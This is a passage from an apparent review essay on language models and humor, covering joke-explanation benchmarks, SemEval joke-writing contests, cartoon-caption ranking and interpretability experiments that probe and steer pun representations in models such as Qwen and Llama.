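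Every sentence in this analysis was a false alarm, so the counts don't measure how well models explain real puns. For the puns they recognized, GPT-4o and R1 correctly named 1.5 to 1.8 of the two words on average.

In *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025) tested models' explanations of real jokes more broadly. They collected 600 jokes, 150 of each of four types: same-spelling puns, sound-alike puns, popular Reddit jokes that need only general knowledge, and popular Reddit jokes about particular people or events. Eight models each explained every joke. One of the researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 5 for accuracy and for completeness, and an explanation counted as good if it scored at least 4 on both. Two outside raters checked a sample and agreed with these pass-or-fail judgments about 80% of the time.

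A statistical model of the results gives a coefficient β for each type of joke, and e^β is the factor by which that type multiplies the odds of a good explanation. The published coefficients don't include one for sound-alike puns, so these puns are presumably the baseline.

| Type of joke | β | Odds of a good explanation, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Same-spelling puns | 0.583 | 1.8 |
| Sound-alike puns | baseline | 1 |
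| Reddit jokes, general knowledge | −0.511 | 0.60 |
| Reddit jokes, topical | −0.574 | 0.56 |

Model size mattered more than joke type, and the odds of a good explanation were about 5.5 times as high for the larger version of a model as for the smaller one. Models left things out more often than they got things wrong, and none reliably explained all four types of joke.

One joke suggests that the detergent brand Tide could afford a Super Bowl commercial because of its new market in teenage snacks. Understanding the joke requires knowing that in 2018 teenagers were daring each other to eat laundry pods. The full-size GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama models all mentioned the dare, while their smaller versions missed it. GPT-4o Mini took the joke to mean that teenagers are messy eaters and so need more detergent.

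This looks like the script theorists' diagnosis of JAPE, that its procedure is adequate but it lacks the knowledge. It also counts against the sceptical view that the models repeat explanations they have read. The jokes were probably in the training data, but Loakman and colleagues searched for published explanations of a sample and rarely found any. A model that connects laundry pods, teenagers and the price of advertising has done more than recognize a familiar format, whatever its internal procedure.

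### Writing jokes that people prefer

ChatGPT's 25 jokes suggested that models could only repeat what they had read. Newer tests make repetition harder by giving the model a topic to joke about. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used Oogiri, a Japanese game in which players improvise funny answers to a prompt. For the prompt "A taxi driver who has awakened", one answer had the driver offering to make a traffic jam "disappear". Crowdworkers rated answers from people and models from 0 to 4 on funniness and other qualities.

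Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1.80 for funniness, GPT-4.1 1.62 and Claude Sonnet 4 1.50. The human answers with the most votes on the original websites averaged 2.56, those with a middling number 1.91, and those with the fewest 1.23. As a control, the researchers paired popular answers with prompts they weren't written for. Raters found these slightly more novel than the models' answers but gave them only 0.68 for funniness. The models' jokes therefore scored higher because they fit the topic, not just because they were strange.

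In 2026 the organizers of SemEval, a yearly set of competitions in language technology, ran a contest in joke writing. Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 1*, describe it as the first shared task on general-purpose humor generation. Systems wrote short jokes in English, Spanish and Chinese, mostly about news headlines. The competition, called MWAHAHA, opened the voting to anyone on the internet, and the organizers turned the votes between pairs of jokes into Elo ratings, as in chess. If two systems have ratings Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the first should win with probability

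P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

The organizers' baseline, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, finished in the top group in all three languages. Šuppa, Ondrejová and colleagues (2026), in *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, built a much more elaborate system that planned each joke around two opposed scripts and a benign violation, wrote twelve candidates, criticized them and picked one. In English its rating was 1045 against the baseline's 1081, which corresponds to winning about 45% of the time, and in Spanish it was 1182 against 1140. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison tests the theories only loosely, because the elaborate system ran on a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it gives no sign that spelling out a theory of humor in the prompt helps a strong model write jokes.

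*lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026) describes a system that generates varied candidate jokes and chooses between them with a learned model of listeners' preferences. It finished in the top group in English and Chinese and in the second group in Spanish. The leaderboard compares systems only with each other, so it doesn't measure how close any of them came to human comedians.

In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) replaced the human voters with AI judges. Nine models wrote jokes for the 300 SemEval prompts and for 400 prompts from a second benchmark, and Llama 3.3 compared the jokes in pairs. GPT-5 won about 84% of its comparisons on each benchmark. HumorGen-7B, a small model trained for humor, came fourth on the first benchmark and third on the second, where it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. *HumorGen* (2026), the paper on that model, also reports that an AI judge ranked the model just behind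 three much larger ones.

Ajayi and Mitra, who also built HumorGen, conclude that skill with comic techniques matters more than model size alone. A sceptic could reply that training on the style of jokes is enough to score well with an AI judge. The human check doesn't settle this, because the judge agreed with people only about as much as they agreed with each other, which was not very closely. On 90 difficult pairs, three people's agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and adding Llama, the AI judge, gave 0.43. Ajayi and Mitra also found that no AI judge rated humor reliably without special instructions.

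### Rating jokes and knowing the audience

Models have done worst at predicting what people find funny, but they can improve quickly with training. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models a description of a *New Yorker* cartoon and two captions, one from the crowd's top ten and one ranked around 1,000th. With careful prompting, GPT-4o picked the better caption 67.3% of the time. After training on 5,580 pairs from 279 cartoons, it reached 82.4% on 100 other cartoons.

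Five experts on the contest averaged 78% on a smaller sample, and their majority vote was right 84% of the time. The best of them, the former *New Yorker* cartoon editor Bob Mankoff, scored 85.3%. The scores show that the model didn't beat him, although one caption in the paper says it did. On a harder set, with captions ranked around 30th and 300th, the trained model scored 63.2%, the average expert 61.6% and Mankoff 68%. The experts saw the cartoons themselves, so the comparison isn't exact, but the model was clearly in their range.

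Most of the improvement came from the human judgments. The trained model reached 79.4% without explanations of the captions, and explanations written by OpenAI's o1-preview added the last 3 points. Before the training, GPT-4o did poorly even with those explanations, more than 85% of which a humor expert judged to be good. A model can therefore be given a good explanation of a joke and still fail to predict whether *New Yorker* readers will like it, because it lacks knowledge of that audience. People outside the audience have the same gap.

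The same caution applies to a test that at first seems to favour the sceptics. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) used records of Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which a player fills the blank on a black card with the funniest of ten white cards. Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played 4,947 rounds twice, with the white cards in a different order each time.

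The models matched the human player's choice in 13% to 18% of rounds, where random picks would match 10%. Ignoring the black card and always picking the white card with the best past record would match 19%. Pairs of models agreed with each other more often, in 21% to 45% of rounds.

Fettach and colleagues then tried to predict the models' choices from each white card's topic and its position in the list, neither of which depends on the setup. DeepSeek favored the third card and Grok the last. Several models also picked cards about bodies and sex more often than people did. These two cues predicted 36% of Grok's choices, although Grok repeated its own choice only 63% of the time when the order changed, which limits how accurate any such prediction can be. For GPT-5.2, the cues predicted 17% of choices, and the model repeated its own choice 50% of the time.

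Some of what looks like a sense of humor in these models is therefore a preference for certain cards in certain places. But human choices were also hard to predict from the setup. A program trained on both the black and the white cards matched people in only 19.8% of rounds, barely better than the popularity rule. The records also contain only one player's choice per round, so we can't tell how often a second person would have agreed. If a model rarely matches that one player, it may have missed the joke, or it may have understood it and preferred another.

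In the Oogiri study, the models' ratings of funniness correlated most closely with novelty, while people's correlated most closely with empathy, meaning how easily they could relate to an answer. That gives researchers a specific cue to look for inside the models.

### Why a good explanation is weak evidence about mechanism

Sceptics and their opponents both quote what models write about jokes. But a model's explanation of a joke can be completely different from how it processed the joke, as research on how models do arithmetic shows.

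*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, traces how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Features on one path estimated the rough size of the answer. On another path, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the two paths gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done this, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens, but they found no sign of that method in the computation.

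Claude learned to explain addition from the many descriptions of how people add in its training text. It learned to add because training pushed it to get sums right. Nothing in training required its explanations to match its method, so a mismatch doesn't mean Claude was hiding anything.

Models' training text also includes Raskin's work, summaries of Suls and many websites that explain jokes. A model asked about the iPhone joke will probably mention incongruity and the two meanings of "battery", whatever it computed when it read the sentence. Prompts can make such an explanation even more likely. The instructions in HumorRank required the judge to tag each winning joke with terms from the General Theory of Verbal Humor. The judge credited incongruity in about a quarter of GPT-5's wins, but this doesn't show that those jokes won because of incongruity.

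If a model correctly explains a new joke, it must have been able to find the second meaning by the time it wrote the explanation. But it may have found that meaning only when asked to explain the joke, and it may not have used it in judging the joke funny.

The reverse can also happen, if a model responds to something it can't describe. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can pass concepts to each other. One model labels texts according to an instruction, such as "mark jokes that end with a surprise." A second model sees only the labeled texts and tries to write the instruction that produced them. The researchers then check how well the new instruction reproduces the first model's labels on other texts.

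Across about 1,200 concepts, models could convey local patterns such as "joke ends with surprise" to each other, but not "comic voice". The trend across models suggests that greater capability may not be enough to change this. People agreed at least moderately on 76% of the concepts that models had trouble conveying. These results fit the sceptics' view that models handle local patterns well and the rest poorly. However, they only measure what models can tell each other, and a model could have a direction for comic voice in its activations and use it without being able to describe it.

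### Many cues and no common joke

The surface-matching view makes predictions that researchers can test without relying on what a model writes. It predicts that a model contains many separate detectors, such as one for "Old … never die", one for talking animals and one for a word that doesn't belong. The model combines their outputs into a judgment but does not represent what the jokes have in common.

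Zangari and Marcuzzo's six patterns are useful for testing the surface view because each comes with equal numbers of puns and non-puns. A probe trained on "Old … never die" sentences, such as "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest," can't succeed by detecting the pattern, because the non-puns have it too. If the surface view is right, a probe trained on one pattern should be about 50% accurate on any other. If the "Old … never die" probe also picked out the puns among "I used to …" sentences, the two kinds of joke would have something in common inside the model.

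That common element could still be a cue, such as an unexpected last word. The altered pun "Old bankers never die, they just lose umbrellas" keeps the pattern and has an odd ending, but it has no second meaning. If the surface view is right, the model's internal joke signal should be as strong for "umbrellas" as for the original "interest". If the model represents the pun, its internal response to the two sentences should differ, even if it calls both of them puns.

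The same method can help distinguish a model that matches the surface of a joke from one that restores a missing pun. When a model labels "Long fairy tales have a tendency to tick" a pun, a researcher can look for "drag on" in its activations at "tick" and afterwards. If the idea is there and deleting it changes the answer, the model had restored the missing joke. If deleting it doesn't change the answer, the form of the sentence was probably enough to produce the label.

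On this view, ablating the detector for one stock opening should also affect only jokes with that opening, whereas ablating a shared joke representation should affect every kind of joke. For the card game, a researcher could keep the ten white cards in place and patch in the activations of a different black card. A model that chooses mostly by topic and position would rarely pick a different white card.

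GPT-4o rejected many more false puns once it had to name the two words, so it may have been able to tell real puns from false ones even when its answers followed the cues. If so, a probe would separate the real puns from the altered ones even where the model's answers did not, and the open question would be why the model didn't use that information.

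## Does a model represent that a text is a joke, and use that representation?

Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the features that sparse autoencoders find, lists a GPT-2 feature under the label "instances of jokes". When the feature is active, GPT-2 becomes more likely to produce "jokes", "joke" and "laughs". Despite its label, the feature can't detect whether a text is a joke, though it can detect the word "joke", even in a complaint about a bad joke. This is because the autoencoder reads the residual stream before GPT-2's first layer has run, when each vector reflects only the word itself and its position. "Battery", for example, has the same vector in the iPhone joke as in a police report with "battery" at the same position.

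Later layers combine information from many words, so a feature there could respond to jokes. Neuronpedia also lists a feature from layer 26 of Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the words "humor", "comedy" and "laughs". The list of promoted words isn't enough to tell whether the feature detects jokes or only discussion of comedy. To find out, a researcher would have to test it on jokes that never mention humor, such as the iPhone joke, and on serious writing that does, such as a theater review.

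A joke representation should distinguish jokes from closely matched texts that aren't jokes. Changing the representation should also change the model's behavior, a test that applies to any probe result.

### Edited headlines and a "laughing head"

*Laughing Heads* (Peyrard, Borges and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to find such a distinction. Its texts came from Unfun.me, an online game in which players change a satirical headline as little as possible to make it pass as serious. One player turned "City opens new art jail" into "City opens new art museum". The two headlines in each of the 23,113 pairs have almost the same topic, length and style.

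The researchers fine-tuned BERT and two related models to identify satirical headlines. The best model was right 78% of the time when given both headlines of a pair and 65% of the time when given one headline at a time. Guessing would score 50% on either test. They also used GPT-2 to pick the less probable headline of each pair, which was correct 70% of the time. Surprise alone thus accounts for most of the success on pairs, but it was nearly useless on single headlines, where it scored 53%.

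BERT has 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. In the version trained on single headlines, one head in the tenth layer attended strongly to the word that a player had changed to remove the joke. The training data did not mark that word.

| Way of guessing the funny word | Correct |
|---|---|
| The word this head attends to most | 37% |
| The last word | 12% |
| The word GPT-2 finds most surprising | 10% |
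| A random word | 8% |

When the researchers replaced the funny word with a random one, the head responded 60% as strongly as before, so surprise explains only part of its behavior.

Peyrard and colleagues tested whether the classifier relied on the funny word by hiding one word at a time. Hiding the funny word changed the classification of 24% of satirical headlines, compared with 13% when another word was hidden. This is evidence that the funny word matters, but it doesn't show that the head does, because the experiment changed only the input. RoBERTa, another relative of BERT, classified single headlines just as accurately without developing such a head, so the task doesn't require one.

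The head may also be detecting absurdity, because an edit that removes the joke usually makes the headline believable too. A third version of each headline, absurd but not funny, would help separate absurdity from humor. These models were also trained specifically to recognize satire, and a model trained only to predict text might contain nothing similar.

*Decoders Laugh as Loud as Encoders* (Borodach, Dandekar and colleagues, 2025) used a much looser comparison. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and a range of BERT-like models to sort texts into five kinds of joke and a sixth class of ordinary sentences. GPT-4o's F1 score, averaged over the six classes, was 0.85, and RoBERTa's was 0.86. The researchers assumed that a model that classifies jokes well understands them.

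Their data don't justify that assumption. The jokes came from joke websites and the ordinary sentences from a separate collection. All the dark jokes came from one site, so a model could learn that site's style. Borodach and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length, jargon or topic, and that most of their absurd jokes were about politics. The test set was also small, with about 140 texts. Only about six were social commentary jokes, which together counted as much in the average as about 70 ordinary sentences. The study did not examine activations. De Ponte objects more generally that models like these don't help to confirm or refute theories of how humor works, because nobody can see what they rely on.

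### Puns that prime other puns

Neural Mechanics tested models that had not been trained to classify jokes. The project gave its 205 unfinished puns to five Llama models with 3 billion (3B) to 405 billion parameters. Each model completed each sentence 21 times, once with its most likely answer and 20 times with some randomness. Claude then classified any completion not already on the project's lists as a straight ending, a pun or a word that didn't fit.

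The average rate of pun endings rose from 16% in the smallest model to 41% in the largest, but the rate varied widely between jokes. For 24 of them, every model usually produced the pun. In one of these, an arctic navigator was popular at parties because he could break the "ice". Completing that joke is little evidence that a model understands humor, since "break the ice" is a common idiom and almost nothing else fits.

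At the other extreme, there were 88 jokes that the models almost never completed as puns. For "The tailor won his court case because he had an excellent", every model answered "lawyer" rather than "suit". Model size mattered most for 42 jokes in between. The 3B and 8B models always called the crab who never shared his toys "greedy", while the 405B model always called him "shellfish".

The project then tested whether preceding puns would change the endings. It made two prompts from each of 50 of the 88 difficult jokes, 100 in all, by putting two other joke setups before the joke. In one prompt these setups had pun endings, such as "The dieter went to the paint store to get thinner", and in the other they had straight endings. The first column of figures below covers all 205 jokes, and the others cover only these 50.

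| Model | Puns without context | After straight endings | After puns | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16% | 0% | 2% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 8% | 10% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 14% | 52% | 38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36% | 14% | 50% | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 41% | 22% | 64% | 42 |

Neural Mechanics calls this a "phase transition" between 8B and 70B, and calls the small models "pun-blind". The difference between the small and large models is real. Llama 3.1 70B went from about 7 puns in 50 to 26, far too large a change to be luck. But these five models can't show that the threshold is sudden, because two are the same size and none lies in the almost ninefold gap between 8B and 70B, where the effect could have grown gradually. The models also come from three different Llama releases, so they may differ in more than size.

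The project calls the jump from 2 points to 38 a 19-fold increase. But with 50 jokes, 2 points is a single joke, so one more pun from the 8B model would have halved the ratio. Counting completed words can also make a gradual change look abrupt. If the probability of "suit" rose from 1% to 30% while "lawyer" stayed at 60%, the most likely answer would still be "lawyer". A better test of a threshold would record the probability of each pun ending across several models between 8B and 70B.

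The last sentence is identical in both versions, so the change in how the large models end it must come from information they carried forward from the earlier sentences. That information might be an expectation that the text will be funny, or a simpler pattern of ending with a word related to the odd noun, as "thinner" is to paint, "reception" to antennas and "battery" to iPhones. A useful control would end the dieter's sentence with "brushes", which also goes with paint but has no second meaning. If such endings raised the rate of "battery" just as much, the models would have picked up the association without the pun.

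The straight endings are an imperfect control too, because they complete setups written for jokes. The 405B model still produced puns 22% of the time after straight endings, even though the jokes were chosen because models almost never made the pun. A version with ordinary news sentences would show whether the setups were already suggesting jokes. The project's listed next steps are to find the internal representation and test what happens without it.

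### Computing a pun direction

Northeastern University's *Week 4*, a lesson from the same course, gives students a recipe for those next steps. They run a model on 20 to 30 puns and 20 to 30 other sentences, record the residual stream at the last word, and compute

d = mean(h for puns) − mean(h for other sentences).

The vector d is the "pun direction". A new sentence with vector h gets the score h · d and is classified as a pun if that score is above some cutoff. The students repeat this at an early, a middle and a late layer and check which layer classifies new sentences best. This is a classroom exercise, and no results from it appear to have been published.

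A direction from so few sentences could classify well and still be mostly wrong. Suppose that the vectors have 4,096 dimensions, that sentences vary in each dimension with a standard deviation of 1, and that the true averages for puns and non-puns lie 10 units apart. These numbers are invented, and real activations don't vary so evenly. With n sentences in each group, the cosine between the computed direction and the true one would be about

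10 / √(10² + 2 × 4,096 / n).

For n = 25, the cosine is 0.48, so the computed direction is about 61 degrees from the true one. Along the computed direction, the two averages would still be 4.8 units apart, enough to sort about 99% of new sentences correctly. But deleting that direction would leave 88% of the true difference in place. A researcher who saw no effect from the deletion might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the information. With 205 sentences in each group, the cosine would rise to 0.85.

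The mean difference is nevertheless a reasonable choice for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares directions for truthfulness and sentiment in several models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that detected the concept best was not the one that steered the model best. The better steering directions lay closer to the mean difference. A probe that detects puns very accurately could therefore work poorly for changing how a model handles them.

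The choice of comparison sentences matters at least as much. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier work suggests whether steering succeeds often depends more on the examples used to compute a direction than on the model. If the puns are about animals and the other sentences come from the news, d will contain the difference between animals and news. Zangari and Marcuzzo's altered puns would be a better comparison because they keep the topic and joke format.

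### Reading an activation as words

The Jacobian lens needs no collection of jokes. It is the main tool of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, and it translates an activation into the words that the activation tends to make a model say. The first step is to compute a matrix for each layer ℓ:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ], with t′ ≥ t.

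Here h(ℓ, t) is the vector at word position t after layer ℓ, and h(final, t′) is the last layer's vector at the same position or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives that records how much a small change to each number in the earlier vector would change each number in the final vector. E is an average over positions and over 1,000 ordinary texts. Averaging keeps only what a representation tends to make the model output, because in a single text it might happen to lead to an unrelated word.

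The second step applies the matrix to the activation of interest:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h)).

J_ℓ h estimates what the activation contributes to the final layer, and norm rescales that estimate, as the model does before producing a word. W is the table the model uses to turn a final vector into a score for each word in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which gives a ranked list of words. Each word also has a direction v in the activations, which a researcher can add, subtract or delete.

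At the full stop of the iPhone joke, the lens's list might include "pun" or "electricity", even though the model hasn't output either word. The lens finds only concepts that match a single vocabulary entry, and its lists are mostly uninformative in roughly the first third of the layers.

The lens selects representations by their effect on what a model will say, which is a drawback for a study of humor. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French" while the model read the question. The model answered that the passage was in French and, when asked for an author who wrote in that language, named Victor Hugo. But when told to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed when a French sentence had been inserted into the text. The pattern held across eight passages.

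A model could treat jokes the same way. Removing the direction for "pun" might stop it from calling the iPhone sentence a pun without changing its preference for "battery" as the ending. If "pun" is missing from the lens, that may mean only that nothing in the prompt called for the label. In another of the paper's experiments, Claude predicted an adjective correctly without "adjective" appearing in the lens, and the word appeared only when the question asked for the part of speech.

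The paper also reports how performance on 14 tasks changes when the most active lens directions are removed. Sentiment classification and grammar judgments barely got worse, while translation, summarization and sonnet writing got much worse. Jokes were not among the tasks. If recognizing a joke is like classifying sentiment, a model might still be able to do it after the removal, even if it became much worse at explaining or writing jokes.

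### The boiled egg

The closest thing to a causal test on puns used this lens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, by Neel Nanda, describes his preliminary work with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The model's vocabulary includes Chinese phrases as single tokens, so the lens can find some ideas that would take several English words. Four of these phrases, with meanings such as "what does this mean" and "this sentence", kept appearing when the model read a text whose type was unclear. The researchers call them interpretative meta-tokens because they seem to describe what the model is doing with the text rather than what the text is about.

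They gave Qwen the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Normally it called this a classic pun and explained the two meanings of "beat". They then subtracted the four phrases' directions from the activations at the full stop and at the formatting tokens between the sentence and the answer. Qwen now agreed that boiled eggs make an excellent breakfast and listed their health benefits.

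The pun test had two prompts, the egg sentence and "Time flies like an arrow; Fruit flies like a banana." Qwen answered each 50 times, and another language model judged whether each answer recognized the pun. Subtracting the directions of the meta-tokens lowered the recognition rate, while subtracting those of random tokens had little or no effect. For each prompt and direction, the researchers used the largest strength that left the answers coherent, which makes the comparison with random tokens fairer than one fixed strength would.

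Other details weaken the result. The researchers chose the prompts because the meta-tokens were prominent in them, though not because steering worked on them, and they picked the published answers as good illustrations. A hundred answers to two sentences may not generalize to other sentences, and one of the two is a famous example that Qwen has probably seen many times. The recognition rate also excludes incoherent or off-topic answers, so it can miss some of the damage that steering does.

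Steering at any single position failed, and deleting the directions had little effect. Deletion may have failed only because the lens finds the directions imprecisely. If an activation contains 10 units of the real concept, and the lens direction has a cosine of 0.5 with it, deletion removes 5 units along the lens direction, which lowers the concept by only 2.5. Subtracting 20 units of the lens direction reduces the concept to zero, but also pushes the activation about 17 units in unrelated directions. Nanda gives the same explanation in general terms, and warns that steering might simply break the model, which is hard to rule out.

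The design controls well for topic and style, because the sentence is the same with and without steering. It controls less well for what the model expects to do next. The four phrases also appeared in the lens for crossword clues, poems, quotations and a string of gibberish, so they can't represent "this is a joke". They became rarer when the prompt made the kind of text clear. This pattern fits a signal that the text needs interpreting, which is closer to the error signal in the process theories than to a representation of humor.

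Two further tests support the same interpretation. Subtracting the directions also stopped Qwen from rhyming when it continued a poem. Qwen normally replied with cat puns to prompts such as "Cats are my favorite animal (wordplay)", but the steered model did not follow the explicit hint. Since that sentence contains no pun to detect, the directions may control whether Qwen responds with wordplay when a prompt invites it.

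Steering may also only change what a model says about a pun it still recognizes. Nanda raises this concern about some of Anthropic's experiments, in which removing a concept may only keep the model from mentioning it. Here the researchers did not suppress the word "pun" itself, which helps their case. But a model that no longer tends to ask what a sentence means may also stop explaining sentences, even if it has noticed the double meaning. An answer about nutrition is a reasonable reply to someone who likes eggs, so it doesn't show that the model missed the pun.

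This possibility is harder to dismiss because the steering began at the full stop, too late to alter the vector at "beat". Whatever Qwen had computed about the two meanings at that word was still available when it generated the answer. Either Qwen hadn't computed the second meaning by "beat", or it had and the steering kept that meaning from being used. The researchers could have asked the steered model, without mentioning puns, what else one can do to an egg that fits the last word.

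Nanda's best guess is that the meta-tokens reflect something real in Qwen. The experiment is good evidence that these directions affect whether Qwen comments on a pun, but it doesn't show that Qwen has a representation specific to jokes, or that it needs one to understand them.

### An experiment on edited pairs

A better experiment would start with pairs in which the edit removes the joke and little else, such as the iPhone joke and its teapot version. For the egg joke, the edited sentence could be "A toasted bagel every morning is hard to beat", because "beat" has no cooking sense for a bagel. The researcher would compute a direction from a few hundred such pairs and test it on kinds of pun not included in them. If the direction didn't separate those puns from their edited versions, the researcher would have no general pun direction to remove.

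The next step would be to delete the direction from the punchline onward in finished jokes and throughout the setup in unfinished ones, and to delete random directions as a control.

The test of recognition shouldn't depend on the word "pun". The prompt could show several sentences labeled A or B, with all the puns labeled A, and ask for the label of a new sentence. To test writing, the researcher could measure the probability of each pun ending for the unfinished sentences from Neural Mechanics. A fourth measure should cover ambiguous sentences that aren't jokes, such as crossword clues. The results would help identify what the direction represents.

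| What the direction carries | Calling a text a pun | Sorting into A and B | Finishing with a pun | Understanding other ambiguous text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness to say "pun" | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Expectation of a joke | Falls | Unchanged | Falls | Unchanged |
| A need to interpret the text | Falls | Falls | May fall | Falls |
| That the text is a pun | Falls | Falls | May fall | Unchanged |

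The writing column is uncertain in the last row because an unfinished joke isn't yet a pun. A model might use one representation to recognize a finished pun and another to write one, and a direction computed from finished pairs would then miss the second. If deleting that direction damaged recognition but not writing, the researcher would have to compute another from the setups, by comparing those the model completes as puns with those it completes seriously.

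Adding the direction is as informative as deleting it. If the pun direction is added to the teapot sentence, a model that relies on that direction should put the sentence under A, even though teapots have no batteries. If asked to explain the joke, the model might invent a second meaning, as models did for the altered puns.

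## Does a model hold both meanings of a pun at once?

When Qwen explained the two meanings of "beat" in the boiled-egg sentence, it may have found the second one while reading or only while composing its answer. Theories of humor differ on what should happen during reading. According to script theory, both meanings must be active together, because the joke depends on their opposition. Kao's measures also require both, each with its own supporting words. According to the error-catching theories, the second meaning should replace the first. A model that matches only the surface of jokes doesn't need to hold both meanings or replace one with the other, since it can recognize a joke from a familiar opening and an odd last word.

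### From one vector to one meaning

Before any context comes in, a model has only its stored vector for "battery". *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) describes an account in which such a vector is roughly an average of the word's senses, weighted by how often people use each:

v ≈ p₁v₁ + p₂v₂.

Here v₁ and v₂ stand for the crime and the power cell, and p₁ and p₂ are the fractions of the word's uses that have each meaning. On this account, both meanings are present from the start in any text that contains the word, so finding both in the first layers is not evidence that the model has noticed a pun.

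Attention then brings in the context. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for the attention heads that do this in Pythia, a family of open models. They used sentences that differed in one word before an ambiguous noun, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". In the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, one head directed 76% of its attention from the noun to the word that differed. But when they inserted words between the two, as in "friendly sort of lamb", that head mostly attended to "of", the word just before the noun.

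They then stopped the heads from attending selectively to particular words. To measure the effect, they checked how well distances between the model's vectors predicted people's ratings of how related two uses of a word are. In the smallest model, disabling the best candidates lowered performance by about a fifth, beyond the drop from disabling other heads. In a model with 410 million parameters, some heads attended to the clue even when its position or part of speech changed, yet disabling six of them made almost no difference. Larger models seem to have several ways of producing the same result, so removing one component probably won't remove a meaning.

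*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) found that autoencoder features in GPT-2 begin to separate a word's senses clearly at around the sixth layer. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) followed ambiguous words through every layer of three models. It compared a word's vectors in two contexts, such as "cloud" in "the dark cloud" and "the data cloud". The vectors moved apart up to the middle layers and then partly came back together. In Qwen2.5-32B, the median cosine distance was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle and 0.42 in the late ones. But the next-word predictions kept growing further apart. A researcher who measured only late-layer distances could conclude that the model had merged two senses it still treated differently.

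Scott and colleagues also swapped a word's vectors between sentences. After a swap in the late layers, about 95% of the ten most likely next words matched those of the other sentence. This is close to inevitable, because the model computes its prediction from the last layer's vector. Swaps in the middle layers are more informative. They produced a match of 56% to 79%, compared with 23% to 41% in the early layers, which indicates that the middle-layer vectors already contained much of the information about the word's sense. Some of the published examples can't test this, though. In "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", the clue comes after "bank", so a left-to-right model has the same vector at that word in both sentences.

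These studies used contexts that favor one sense of a word, but a pun's context favors two. The model might settle on one sense or keep both, and no published study seems to have traced through the layers which of these happens.

### Two readings of an unfinished sentence

The closest direct evidence comes from garden-path sentences, which first suggest one grammatical structure and then turn out to have another. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied fragments such as "After the politician signed the bill", where "the bill" is the object of "signed" if a comma comes next, but the subject of a new clause if "was" comes next. The study measured a model's preference between the two continuations and used sparse autoencoders to find the features that influenced it.

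In Pythia-70m, many of those features had a grammatical meaning. One group responded to objects and made a comma more likely, while another responded to subjects and made "was" more likely. A third marked the end of a clause, which falls at "bill" on the first reading and at "signed" on the second. The researchers turned up the subject features at "bill", turned off the object features and moved the clause-end marker to "signed". This reversed the model's preference. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. The reversal also occurred in a larger set of 7,952 sentences of this type.

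Features for both readings were active at the same time. On average, more than half the features for each reading were active, which could not happen if every sentence activated the features for only one reading. A separate probe for grammatical relations also gave both readings a moderate probability in every layer but the last, where the probe worked poorly.

The features still don't fully account for the model's preference. They reproduced only 20% of it for one type of sentence. For sentences like the one about the politician, they produced 348% of it, probably because the set left out many features that favor the comma.

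Training gives a model a reason to keep both readings of an unfinished sentence. As Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, explain, the best prediction of the next word is an average over the possible structures s of the text so far:

P(next word | text) = Σₛ P(next word | s, text) P(s | text).

A model that dropped the less likely structure would be bad at predicting "was". Keeping both meanings helps prediction less after a pun, because the words that follow "charged with battery" seldom depend on the electrical meaning. The garden-path study shows that a model can keep two readings active while the next word could still decide between them, but not that it keeps both after the sentence ends.

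Timkey and colleagues also tested whether people find garden paths hard because they keep fewer readings open than models do. They varied how many structures a model tracked, from 1,000 down to one. Tracking fewer made the correction more surprising. But even a model forced into the wrong reading predicted far smaller delays than people's, which exceed 300 milliseconds for one type of sentence. The team concludes that people probably need a further process, such as reanalyzing the sentence. This fits the error-catching theories as accounts of people, but leaves open whether models reanalyze anything.

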